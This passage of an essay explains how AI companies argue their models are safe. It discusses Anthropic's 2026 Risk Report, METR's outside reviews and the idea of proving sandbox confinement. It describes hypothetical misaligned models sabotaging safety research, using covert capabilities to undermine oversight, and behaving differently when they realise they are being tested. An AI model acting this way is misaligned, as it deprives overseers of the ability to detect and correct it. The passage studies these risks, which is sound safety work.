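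The proof also shows that the sensor only has to get the sign of x right. A reading of 0.3 instead of 0.9 is good enough, but a reading of −0.01 instead of 0.01 could send the mouse the wrong way. People can therefore ignore errors in the strength of the reading and test the sensor where the two smells are nearly equal. Although MIRI warned about "provable" safety, it valued proofs for this kind of precision and as a complement to testing.

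### How companies argue that their models are safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an assurance argument about real AI systems. It considers the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems will tamper with them in a way that makes serious harm more likely later, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

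The argument has eight main claims, none of which is a theorem. Some are about how likely misalignment is, such as the claim that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Others are about whether Anthropic would prevent the harm in time. The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" rather than numbers, so we can't add up the doubt as we did for the mouse.

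For one kind of harm, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably try to cause it more than once, that many of the attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, that Anthropic would detect at least one, and that it would then act in time. If each of these claims had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 66 per cent.

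Much of the case also depends on the single claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", by which Anthropic means the ability to deliberately undermine its methods for overseeing them. Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, which is good evidence that there is none if the models lack this ability, but much weaker evidence if they have it. Several of the other claims would then lose support at the same time. Ord and colleagues point out that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first, but arguments that share this premise are not independent.

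Anthropic names some defeaters itself. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, or realise more often that they are being tested. Their abilities might change suddenly as they grow. Some misalignment might also appear only in particular situations and be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects. Other defeaters emerge only after a company has made its assessment. The same blog post reports that Anthropic revised an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons because a gap in one of its classifiers had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

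In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

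In terms of Ord's formula, they relied mostly on a low P(X | not A). If a misaligned model couldn't do much harm, the risk can be low even when the argument that the model is aligned is quite doubtful. This reasoning is sound as long as the model couldn't do much harm, but it gets weaker as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the assessment as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the assessment's publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same.

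METR had raised some of these problems before. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low, partly because the models' abilities were limited. In March, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6, but found several of the smaller claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed. It was also more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Wasil and colleagues quote Richard Feynman's warning about such evidence after the Challenger space shuttle disaster: unless people completely understand a danger, the lack of a catastrophe so far does not guarantee that there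 won't be one next time.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" such cases. Companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. The evidence for the mouse's sensor was better in one respect, because it included 300 runs in the room where people meant to use it.

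Theorems could replace some of the judgements in these cases. For example, one of Anthropic's defences is a sandbox that confines the programs a model runs. If someone proved that the sandbox's code never lets a program write to files outside the sandbox, that would be true whatever the model's goals were, as long as the hardware met the proof's assumptions. The theorem would support the claim that Anthropic can contain a misaligned model, but it would not be evidence that the model is aligned.
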